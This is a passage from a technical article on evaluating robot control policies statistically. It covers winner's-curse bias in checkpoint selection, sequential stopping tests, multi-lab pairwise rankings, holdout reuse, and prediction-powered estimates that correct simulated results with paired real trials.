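|---|---|---|
| No editor | 82.0% | 74.6% |
| Checkpoint at 1.00 million updates | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Checkpoint at 1.49 million updates | 88.0% | 84.1% |
| Checkpoint at 1.73 million updates (selected) | 89.5% | 83.0% |

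The selected checkpoint fell by 6.5 points, but most of that drop probably came from harder test conditions rather than the winner's curse, because the policy without an editor fell by 7.4 points and had not won any selection. The winner's curse is easier to see among the finalists. The selected checkpoint had led the one at 1.49 million updates by 1.5 points and now trailed it by 1.1, though both differences are within the noise. The procedure above includes an unselected reference policy because, without one, nobody could separate the winner's curse from a change in test conditions.

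### Stopping early

A fixed number of trials is inefficient when one policy is obviously better. But a team can't apply an ordinary test after every few trials and stop at the first significant result. If two policies are equally good and the team tests at the 5% level after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 trials of each, the chance of wrongly finding a difference is about 14%. The same problem arises when a team finishes 50 trials, finds no significant difference and adds 20 more.

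Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Snyder and colleagues designed one for robot policies, called STEP. The team first chooses a maximum number of trials per policy, $N$, and a permitted error, $\alpha$. STEP then spreads the error evenly over the trials, so that for any success rate the two policies might share,

$$P(\text{wrongly declaring the new policy better by trial } n) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha n}{N}.$$

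After $n$ trials of each policy, the data consist of two success counts. Before the trials begin, a program computes which pairs of counts should stop the test. For each value of $n$ in turn, it makes this stopping set as large as the error limit permits. After each trial, the evaluator just looks up the current counts to see whether to stop or continue. If the counts never enter the stopping set, the test ends without a decision.

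Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to recorded results from real robots. The table shows how many trials of each policy the test would have used with $\alpha$ at 5%.

| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum | Trials used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late checkpoints | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Folding a towel, same data | 56% and 92% | 500 | 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
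| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 added only four trials in the towel comparison, so a team loses little by setting a high limit. The carrot comparison involves the same two policies that were 50 points apart in the WorldGym study. On this one task, after 100 trials of each policy, the 95% interval for OpenVLA's lead ran from about −4 to 20 points. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the team would need a maximum of about 500 trials if the observed rates were the true ones. The formula above gives 490.

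In a simulated comparison over three tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while two earlier sequential methods needed 554 and 578. One of those methods sets no maximum number of trials, but it detects small differences less often within a fixed number of trials.

STEP works only with pass-or-fail results and assumes that the trials are independent draws from the same conditions. Early stopping also makes the estimated gap too large on average, because a test tends to end when the better policy has had a lucky run. A team that needs an accurate success rate as well as a ranking should keep running the winner after the test ends.

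### Trials across many laboratories

The Toyota design controls the conditions tightly, which limits how many different scenes it can cover. To test policies meant to work in many places, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks, using the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server drew two of seven policies at random and hid their identities. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting states, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and said which was better and why.

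The results have to be combined, since no two comparisons took place under the same conditions. The usual Bradley-Terry model gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets the chance that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B at $1/(1+e^{\theta_B-\theta_A})$. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because comparing two policies on a task that is far too easy or too hard for both gives little information about which is better.

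After 612 comparisons, the evaluators' ranking was closer to a reference ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The reference ranking came from 4,284 trials in which the evaluators ran all seven policies on each of their tasks. It therefore shares tasks, evaluators and some trials with the comparison-based ranking, which gives that ranking an advantage over the conventional one.

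This design suits a general-purpose policy better than a policy for one job in one factory, whose developers need results from that factory. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that RoboArena uses a single type of robot and makes it hard to vary one factor at a time. RoboColosseum can focus trials on pairs of policies whose order is still uncertain, which saves trials in the same way as dropping the weakest candidates early.

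### How the test set wears out

When a team uses real trials to pick the best policy from the shortlist, those trials become part of the selection, and the winner's curse recurs on a smaller scale. If five policies each have a true success rate of 70% and each gets 40 trials, the highest observed success rate averages about 78%.

As with simulated scores, the remedy is to run the chosen policy again from new starting states and report only those trials, because they had no influence on the choice. A team with 200 trials might run 24 on each of five candidates and keep 80 for the winner. In simulation, *GenPA* (2026) selects checkpoints with a first scan, then evaluates the selected ones separately with three random seeds. A team can use fewer trials by committing to the world model's first choice before the trials begin. That policy's success rate in the real trials is then free of selection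 bias, as long as the team doesn't switch to another policy afterwards.

A more gradual problem arises over several rounds of development, as the team collects demonstrations of the situations that caused failures, retrains the policy and tests it again from the same starting states. The new policy has learned partly from the test, so its success rate may rise on those forty arrangements of cups and plates but hardly at all on others. Retraining the world model on the test recordings has a similar effect, since the model becomes most accurate in the scenes where the team checks it.

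RoboArena is less exposed to this because evaluators keep inventing new scenes. Atreya and colleagues still list Goodhart's law among its limitations, since developers may start to optimise for the ranking itself.

### Reusing a holdout

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem with a holdout, the data they set aside to test finished models. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that protects the holdout by revealing as little about it as possible. An analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm compares the quantity's average on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two averages are close, the analyst learns only that they agree; otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout average with random noise added.

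An analyst who rarely overfits therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout and can keep using it. The number of questions the analyst can test on the holdout grows exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows no faster than the square of that size.

Robot teams gain much less from this method. Checking another model on recorded data takes almost no effort, but testing a new policy requires new real trials even if the starting states are old. Drawing new starting states for those trials adds little work and needs no special algorithm. The team loses the matched comparison with earlier policies, but it can restore that by running the current policy from the new states too.

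Adding noise to a reused holdout also gives weak guarantees for small samples. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, compared methods that do this with using a fresh part of the data each time. The noisy methods had better guarantees only when both the dataset and the number of rounds were large. Suppose a team has 400 starting states, plans ten rounds of development, and wants 95% confidence that all ten measured success rates are within a given margin of the true rates. Using 40 fresh states per round guarantees a margin of about 27 points. Reusing all 400 with added noise guarantees a margin of about 54 points, even with the paper's improved formula, and takes ten times as many trials. The guarantee has to hold against an analyst who tries to overfit, so an honest team's errors would be far smaller, but the team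 can't know by how much.

Their alternative, Guess and Check, lets the analyst propose an estimate and a margin by any method, then tests the proposal against a holdout. Later margins widen noticeably only after a wrong guess. With only 40 held-back trials, though, a basic version of the check can't confirm a margin below about 24 points, even in the first round. These methods suit large sets of logged data, where a team can score hundreds of policies without running any of them.

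Revealing little is still useful in a simpler form. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that keeps a machine-learning competition's leaderboard accurate. The algorithm publishes a new best score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. A second method from Dwork and colleagues answers only yes-or-no questions about the holdout.

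A robot team could do the same with a sealed set of 40 starting states. An independent operator runs each new policy from those states and tells the developers only whether it succeeded at least 35 times. A policy with a true success rate of 70% has a 0.9% chance of passing, while a 90% policy has about a 79% chance. If the developers stop at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so they can't use the answers to tune a policy to those 40 states. Over five attempts, the chance that any 70% policy passes is then at most 4.3%.

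When trials are sealed, developers can't see videos of the failures, which are often the most useful result of a real trial. A team can run separate open trials to find faults and keep the sealed ones for deciding what to deploy.

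## Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A team can run only a few real trials, and the evaluator's bias affects every simulated one. The team can use the real trials to estimate this bias, then subtract it from the average result of many simulated trials.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated trials. The team also runs 50 paired trials, each with one real and one simulated run from the same starting state. The policy succeeds in 78% of these simulated runs and 62% of the real ones. The simulation therefore appears to overstate success by 16 points, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 16, or 64%.

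That is slightly more than the 62% from the real runs alone, because the estimate adjusts for the difficulty of these 50 starting states. The policy scored 78% on them in simulation and 80% on the others, which suggests that they were a little harder than average.

Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots and gives the classification of galaxies as an earlier use. For galaxies, a vision model labels a huge number of images, people label a few of them, and the difference between the two sets of labels on those few corrects the model's total.

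### Why the bias cancels

Let $F_i$ and $G_i$ be the real and simulated results of pair $i$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $G'_j$ be the results of the other simulated trials. With $n$ pairs and $N$ other trials, the estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - G_i).$$

The first average has an expected value of $J + b$, where $J$ is the real success rate and $b$ is the model bias. The second has an expected value of $J - (J + b)$, or $-b$. Their sum therefore has an expected value of $J$, however large the bias is.

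The bias cancels only if both sets of starting states come from the same conditions. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw all the starting states first and then randomly pick which ones get a real trial. The world model, its settings and the judge must also be the same for both sets. If a team used fewer denoising steps in the large set to save computation, that set would have a different bias from the pairs.

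### When simulation helps

The correction adds noise of its own. Let $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_G$ be the standard deviations of a single real and a single simulated result, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two results in a pair. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_G^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_F\sigma_G}{n} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{N},$$

compared with $\sigma_F^2/n$ for the real trials alone. When simulated trials are abundant, the last term vanishes, and the combined estimate is more precise only if $\rho$ is greater than $\sigma_G/(2\sigma_F)$. With equal variances, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. At 0.6, the variance is 0.8 times that of the real trials alone, so 50 pairs are worth about 62 real trials. At zero, the variance doubles, and the team would have done better to ignore the simulator.

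A weight $\beta$ on the simulated results fixes this. Writing averages with a bar, the weighted estimate is

$$\hat J_\beta = \bar F + \beta\,(\bar G' - \bar G).$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the plain version, and with $\beta = 0$ it uses only the real trials. It is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. The simulated result serves here as a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and has an average that is easier to estimate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the weight that minimises the variance, and the variance it gives:

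$$\beta^* = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\rho\,\sigma_F}{\sigma_G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat J_{\beta^*}) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

The table shows how many real trials 50 pairs are worth when the variances are equal and simulation is abundant.

| Correlation | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 78 |
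| 0.8 | 125 | 139 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 263 |

In practice a team has to estimate the weight from the pairs, which costs a little precision.

The averages in the opening example don't determine the correlation. Both rows below have 78% simulated and 62% real successes in 50 pairs, and both give a plain estimate of 64%. The standard error from the real trials alone would be 6.9 percentage points.

| Both succeed | Only simulated succeeds | Only real succeeds | Both fail | Correlation | Standard error (points) |
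|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.58 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 15 | 7 | 4 | −0.02 | 9.1 |

Simulation is abundant only if the trials start from many different states. A video world model needs a photograph of each starting scene, so someone has to arrange the objects even if the robot never moves. With 200 extra photographs and a correlation of 0.6 between real and simulated results, 50 paired real and simulated trials give an estimate about as precise as 70 real trials would if the best weight is used, but only as precise as 48 with the plain correction.

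### A perfect simulator can still correlate poorly

Suppose that half of the starting states are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Even a simulator that reproduces these chances exactly can't determine whether a particular real run will succeed. The correlation between one simulated run and one real run is 0.38, and with the plain correction, 50 real trials give an estimate only as precise as 40 real trials would give without it.

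Running the simulator many times from each starting state and averaging the outcomes removes random variation from the simulated results, but not the model's bias. This raises the correlation to 0.61. The averages also vary less than single results, so with the plain correction, 50 real trials now give as precise an estimate as 80 would alone.

### SureSim

Badithela and colleagues tested their version, SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects, using a physics simulator rather than a learned world model. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They also matched the simulated arm, cameras, table and lighting to the real ones. For the additional simulated trials, they used up to 2,100 objects from an existing library.

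Badithela and colleagues tested two policies. One had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The other was π0, trained further to put each of seven objects into a box. Trials could earn partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp. To raise the correlation between simulated and real scores, they used the same random seeds in simulation and on the real robot. They also averaged 20 simulated runs for each real one, starting from positions within a few centimetres of the real starting position.

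Each test used 60 pairs. For the tomato policy, each pair covered one object, with its score averaged over five starting positions, so 60 pairs took 300 real runs. For π0, each pair covered one object in one position. Badithela and colleagues repeated the random draw of 60 pairs 100 times and compared the resulting 90% confidence intervals with intervals from real trials alone.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
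|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last test, π0 earned 98% of the possible score, so the simulator had very little variation to predict. Subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance.

The two π0 tests differ only in that one includes a fourth starting position, which was hard both in simulation and in reality. Most of the correlation of 0.59 therefore seems to come from lower simulated scores at this position. A team could account for the difference between positions without a simulator. The published averages imply that π0 scored about 35% from the fourth position and 98% from the others. If the four positions were equally likely, running exactly a quarter of the real trials from each would have cut the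 variance from 0.138 to about 0.063, compared with 0.090 using simulation.

The library objects are another weakness. In the test with four positions, π0 averaged 82.0% in simulation on models of the real objects and 77.2% on the library objects. Both figures are averages over 100 draws, so the two sets probably do differ in difficulty. The estimator corrects for the gap as if the paired objects were an unusually easy sample, which lowers the result by almost five points. Badithela and colleagues say that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

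Adding simulated trials stopped helping much fairly quickly. For π0 with four positions, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 extra simulated trials, because the 60 pairs limited how precisely the simulator's bias could be estimated.

### Intervals that hold in small samples

For the tomato policy, subtracting the simulated scores nearly halved the variance, but SureSim's interval was only 14% narrower than the one from real trials alone. This is partly because SureSim guarantees that its intervals contain the true average with the stated probability for any number of trials, which makes them wider.

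The guarantee comes from imaginary bets. To test whether the true average could be $m$, a bettor starts with one unit of money and repeatedly stakes part of it on the next result being above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the bettor has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units. The 90% interval consists of the values of $m$ for which the bettor didn't reach ten units. The method requires only that the trials are independent and the scores lie within known limits. Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use betting to construct the estimate itself and prove conditions under which that estimate beats the average of the real trials.

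Badithela and colleagues criticise the intervals that Luo and colleagues use with the weighted estimate. Those intervals can be based on Chebyshev's inequality, by which an error exceeds $k$ standard errors with probability at most $1/k^2$. The inequality requires the true standard error, but a team can only estimate it from its pairs. If that estimate is too low, the interval may be too narrow. Using the same pairs to choose the weight also introduces a small bias, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

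In tests on artificial data with 100 pairs, the control-variate intervals missed the true average too often in some settings, and the misses became more frequent as simulated trials were added. This happened where the intervals were narrower than SureSim's. The size of the failure is surprising, because a 90% Chebyshev interval extends 3.2 standard errors on each side, while a normal approximation needs only 1.6. The estimated variance would have to be almost four times too small to cancel that extra width. Badithela and colleagues attribute the misses to bias in the estimator.

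Chebyshev intervals, by contrast, are too wide at high confidence levels. At 99% they extend ten standard errors on each side, compared with 2.6 for the normal approximation. In a comparison of two simulators, they became wider than intervals that used no simulation.

### The driving study

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, had much larger savings. They used a neural simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, and paired each real drive with its reconstruction under the same driving policy. For drives through intersections, they used 138 pairs and 781 additional simulated drives to estimate the average distance to the nearest other vehicle.

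The correlation was 0.995, and the weighted estimate had 83% less variance than an estimate from the real drives alone. Matching that variance without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. This is close to the maximum of 919, which would require a perfect simulator that made each of the 781 simulated drives as informative as a real one.

A reconstruction of a recorded scene already contains the other vehicles, so it should predict the distance to them well. It is much harder to predict whether a policy will crash or a gripper will hold a carrot in a single trial. Luo and colleagues note that their method covers only averages, which can hide rare but serious failures.

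Their results were very different for a four-legged robot walking at a commanded velocity, where the correlation between real and simulated tracking errors was only 0.07. With 200 pairs, the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by less than half a percent. They then trained a small network on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the real errors, but only 150 pairs remained for the estimate. The variance ended 6% below that of the real trials alone, about the same reduction as 12 extra real trials would give.

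The network used the command, which shows that a control variate doesn't have to be a simulated result. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) dropped the pairing. For a robot that stacks blocks, they trained a network to predict success from a photograph of the starting scene, using 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy and then 100 real runs. They also photographed 200 more starting arrangements without running the robot. The network's average prediction on those photographs, corrected by its average error on the real runs, gave a more precise estimate of the success rate than the real runs alone.

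They also used evaluations of five earlier versions of a driving policy to help evaluate a sixth, which reduced the variance by 38%. That experiment replaced real driving with a full simulation in which the car's actions affect what happens next.

### MetaFine

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes prediction-powered inference in MetaFine, a framework for testing robots on precise tasks. A laboratory scans its workspace with a phone, and MetaFine turns the scan into a simulated scene. MetaFine then prescribes the starting positions, including those that need a real trial, so the laboratory can't pick favourable ones.

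They tested the method on grasping an E-shaped block. For each of two policies, they ran 1,000 simulated trials, three separate sets of 20 paired trials, and 300 real trials as a reference.

| Policy | Real trials alone, three sets | Combined estimate, three sets | 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The combined estimates vary much less, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction substantially reduces the variance, but the individual pairs don't support this. The real and simulated results agreed in 41 of 60 pairs for π0.5 (a correlation of 0.32) and 45 of 60 for π0 (0.48). Because the real and simulated results have nearly equal variances, both correlations are too low for the plain correction to help. The standard error of a combined estimate from 20 pairs should be about 12 points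 for π0.5 and 11 for π0, slightly larger than for 20 real trials alone.

Three sets per policy are too few to measure a spread, and the close agreement may be luck. With the best weight, 20 pairs would have been as informative as about 22 real trials for π0.5 and 26 for π0.

### Pairs from learned world models

Badithela and colleagues ask for similar tests with video world models. Several groups now have suitable data, but most report agreement on overall success rates rather than on individual trials. Tu and colleagues compared six policies on the same 90 real sessions and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. Li and colleagues compared 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, using a physics simulator as the reference, and found a rank correlation of 0.94.

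Neither figure shows whether a world model would help here. A model could predict every policy's success rate correctly but assign the successes to the wrong trials, so that its predictions correlate perfectly with real results across policies but not at all across one policy's trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says that predictive evaluators need validation against paired real outcomes "at clearly defined evaluation units". For this estimator, the unit is a single trial of one policy.

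*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across trials. Its model replayed 105 real trials, 15 from each of seven policies. The reported rates imply that it reproduced 3 of the 9 real successes and 89 of the 96 real failures, a correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, combining 50 real trials with simulated ones would give about the same precision as 32 real trials alone under the plain correction, or 53 with the best weight. The correlation is very uncertain because there were only nine real successes, and it pools seven policies.

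In these three studies, the world model also received a recorded or supplied sequence of actions, so the policy did not respond to the generated frames. A team can't get thousands of additional trials by replaying real ones, because each replay needs a real trial first. For those, the team has to let the policy act on the generated frames, where accumulating errors could lower the correlation further.

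### Choosing where to run the real trials

A real trial is most informative where the simulator is likely to be wrong. Badithela and colleagues pick starting states at random and suggest favouring such cases as future work. To keep the estimate unbiased, a team can give each of $M$ starting states its own probability $p_i$ of getting a real trial and use

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[G_i + \frac{\xi_i}{p_i}(F_i - G_i)\right],$$

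where $\xi_i$ is 1 if state $i$ gets a real trial and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $p_i$ prevents the favoured states from counting too much, as importance weights do for logged runs.

Suppose that simulation and reality disagree in 2% of trials in half of the scenes and in 40% in the other half, equally often in each direction. If the team runs about four-fifths of its real trials in the half with more disagreement, 50 trials are as useful as 70 split evenly. But the team has to guess beforehand where the disagreements are, and a very small $p_i$ where they turn out to be common can give a single trial an enormous weight.

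Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, choose which real trials to run without using a simulator. They varied the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint, and ran 2,331 real trials over three tasks. Their method first tests the policy under a few random conditions, then fits a statistical model that predicts its score under every other condition and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then selects the condition whose result should be most informative, runs that trial, refits the model and repeats.

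With a budget of 100 trials, the method typically saved 20 to 40 compared with random testing. It also maps where the policy works and where it fails, which helps a team decide what demonstrations to collect next. A plain average of the chosen trials would be misleading because the method deliberately tests some conditions more than others. An overall success rate has to come from the fitted model, so its accuracy depends on the model's accuracy.

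### Estimates for a selected policy

The combined estimate is unbiased for any policy that the team fixed before running its paired trials, no matter how the team chose it. Even if the policy beat thousands of other candidates by exploiting the world model, the new pairs will reveal the resulting bias.

Simulated trials can become useless when a policy exploits the world model. If the policy succeeds in every simulated trial, the plain estimate is 100% minus the gap between the simulated and real success rates in the paired trials, which equals the success rate in the real trials alone. A correlation between simulated and real results measured on an earlier policy also may not hold for a policy trained inside the model.

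The simulated average must also come from rollouts and starting states that were not used in the selection. Suppose a team uses the winning score from the earlier example of fifty equally good checkpoints as the first term of the estimate and runs new pairs for the second. The pairs remove the model bias, but the estimate still includes the 16 points that the score gained by luck.

Choosing the policy on the paired trials reintroduces the winner's curse. In the earlier example of five equally good policies with 40 real trials each, the highest result was about 8 points too high on average. If each real trial is paired with a simulated one and the correlation is 0.6, the highest combined estimate is still almost 7 points too high on average, even with the best weight. Simulation reduces this bias only in proportion to the reduction in standard error.

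The same rule applies to the world model. If a team retrains it on the recordings of the 50 real trials, the model may reproduce those outcomes almost perfectly. The average difference in the pairs then falls to nearly zero, and the estimate returns to the model's uncorrected score on the other trials. *X4Val* explains that the predictor can have any amount of bias, provided that the team chose it independently of the real results used for the correction. Its experiments use cross-fitting to avoid wasting data. The team divides the real trials into groups and corrects each group with a predictor trained on the others. This is practical for a small network but slow for a video model that takes days to train, because each group needs its own training run.

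A team that has already used its pairs to choose a policy can run new pairs for the winner, or it can calculate intervals that hold for all candidates at once. With the Bonferroni correction, each of five candidates needs a 99% interval, and the winner's interval then holds with 95% confidence however the team chose the winner. The estimate at the centre of that interval is still too high on average.

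Suppose 200 pairs of real and simulated trials are available, the correlation within pairs is 0.6, and true success rates are near 70%. Giving 40 pairs to each of five policies produces joint intervals of about ±15 points. Using 24 pairs on each policy to choose a winner and the other 80 to evaluate it narrows the winner's interval to about ±8 points, but the choice is less reliable. With fifty candidates, each joint interval needs a confidence level of 99.9%. At that level, a Chebyshev interval extends almost 32 standard errors on each side, compared with 3.3 for a normal approximation.
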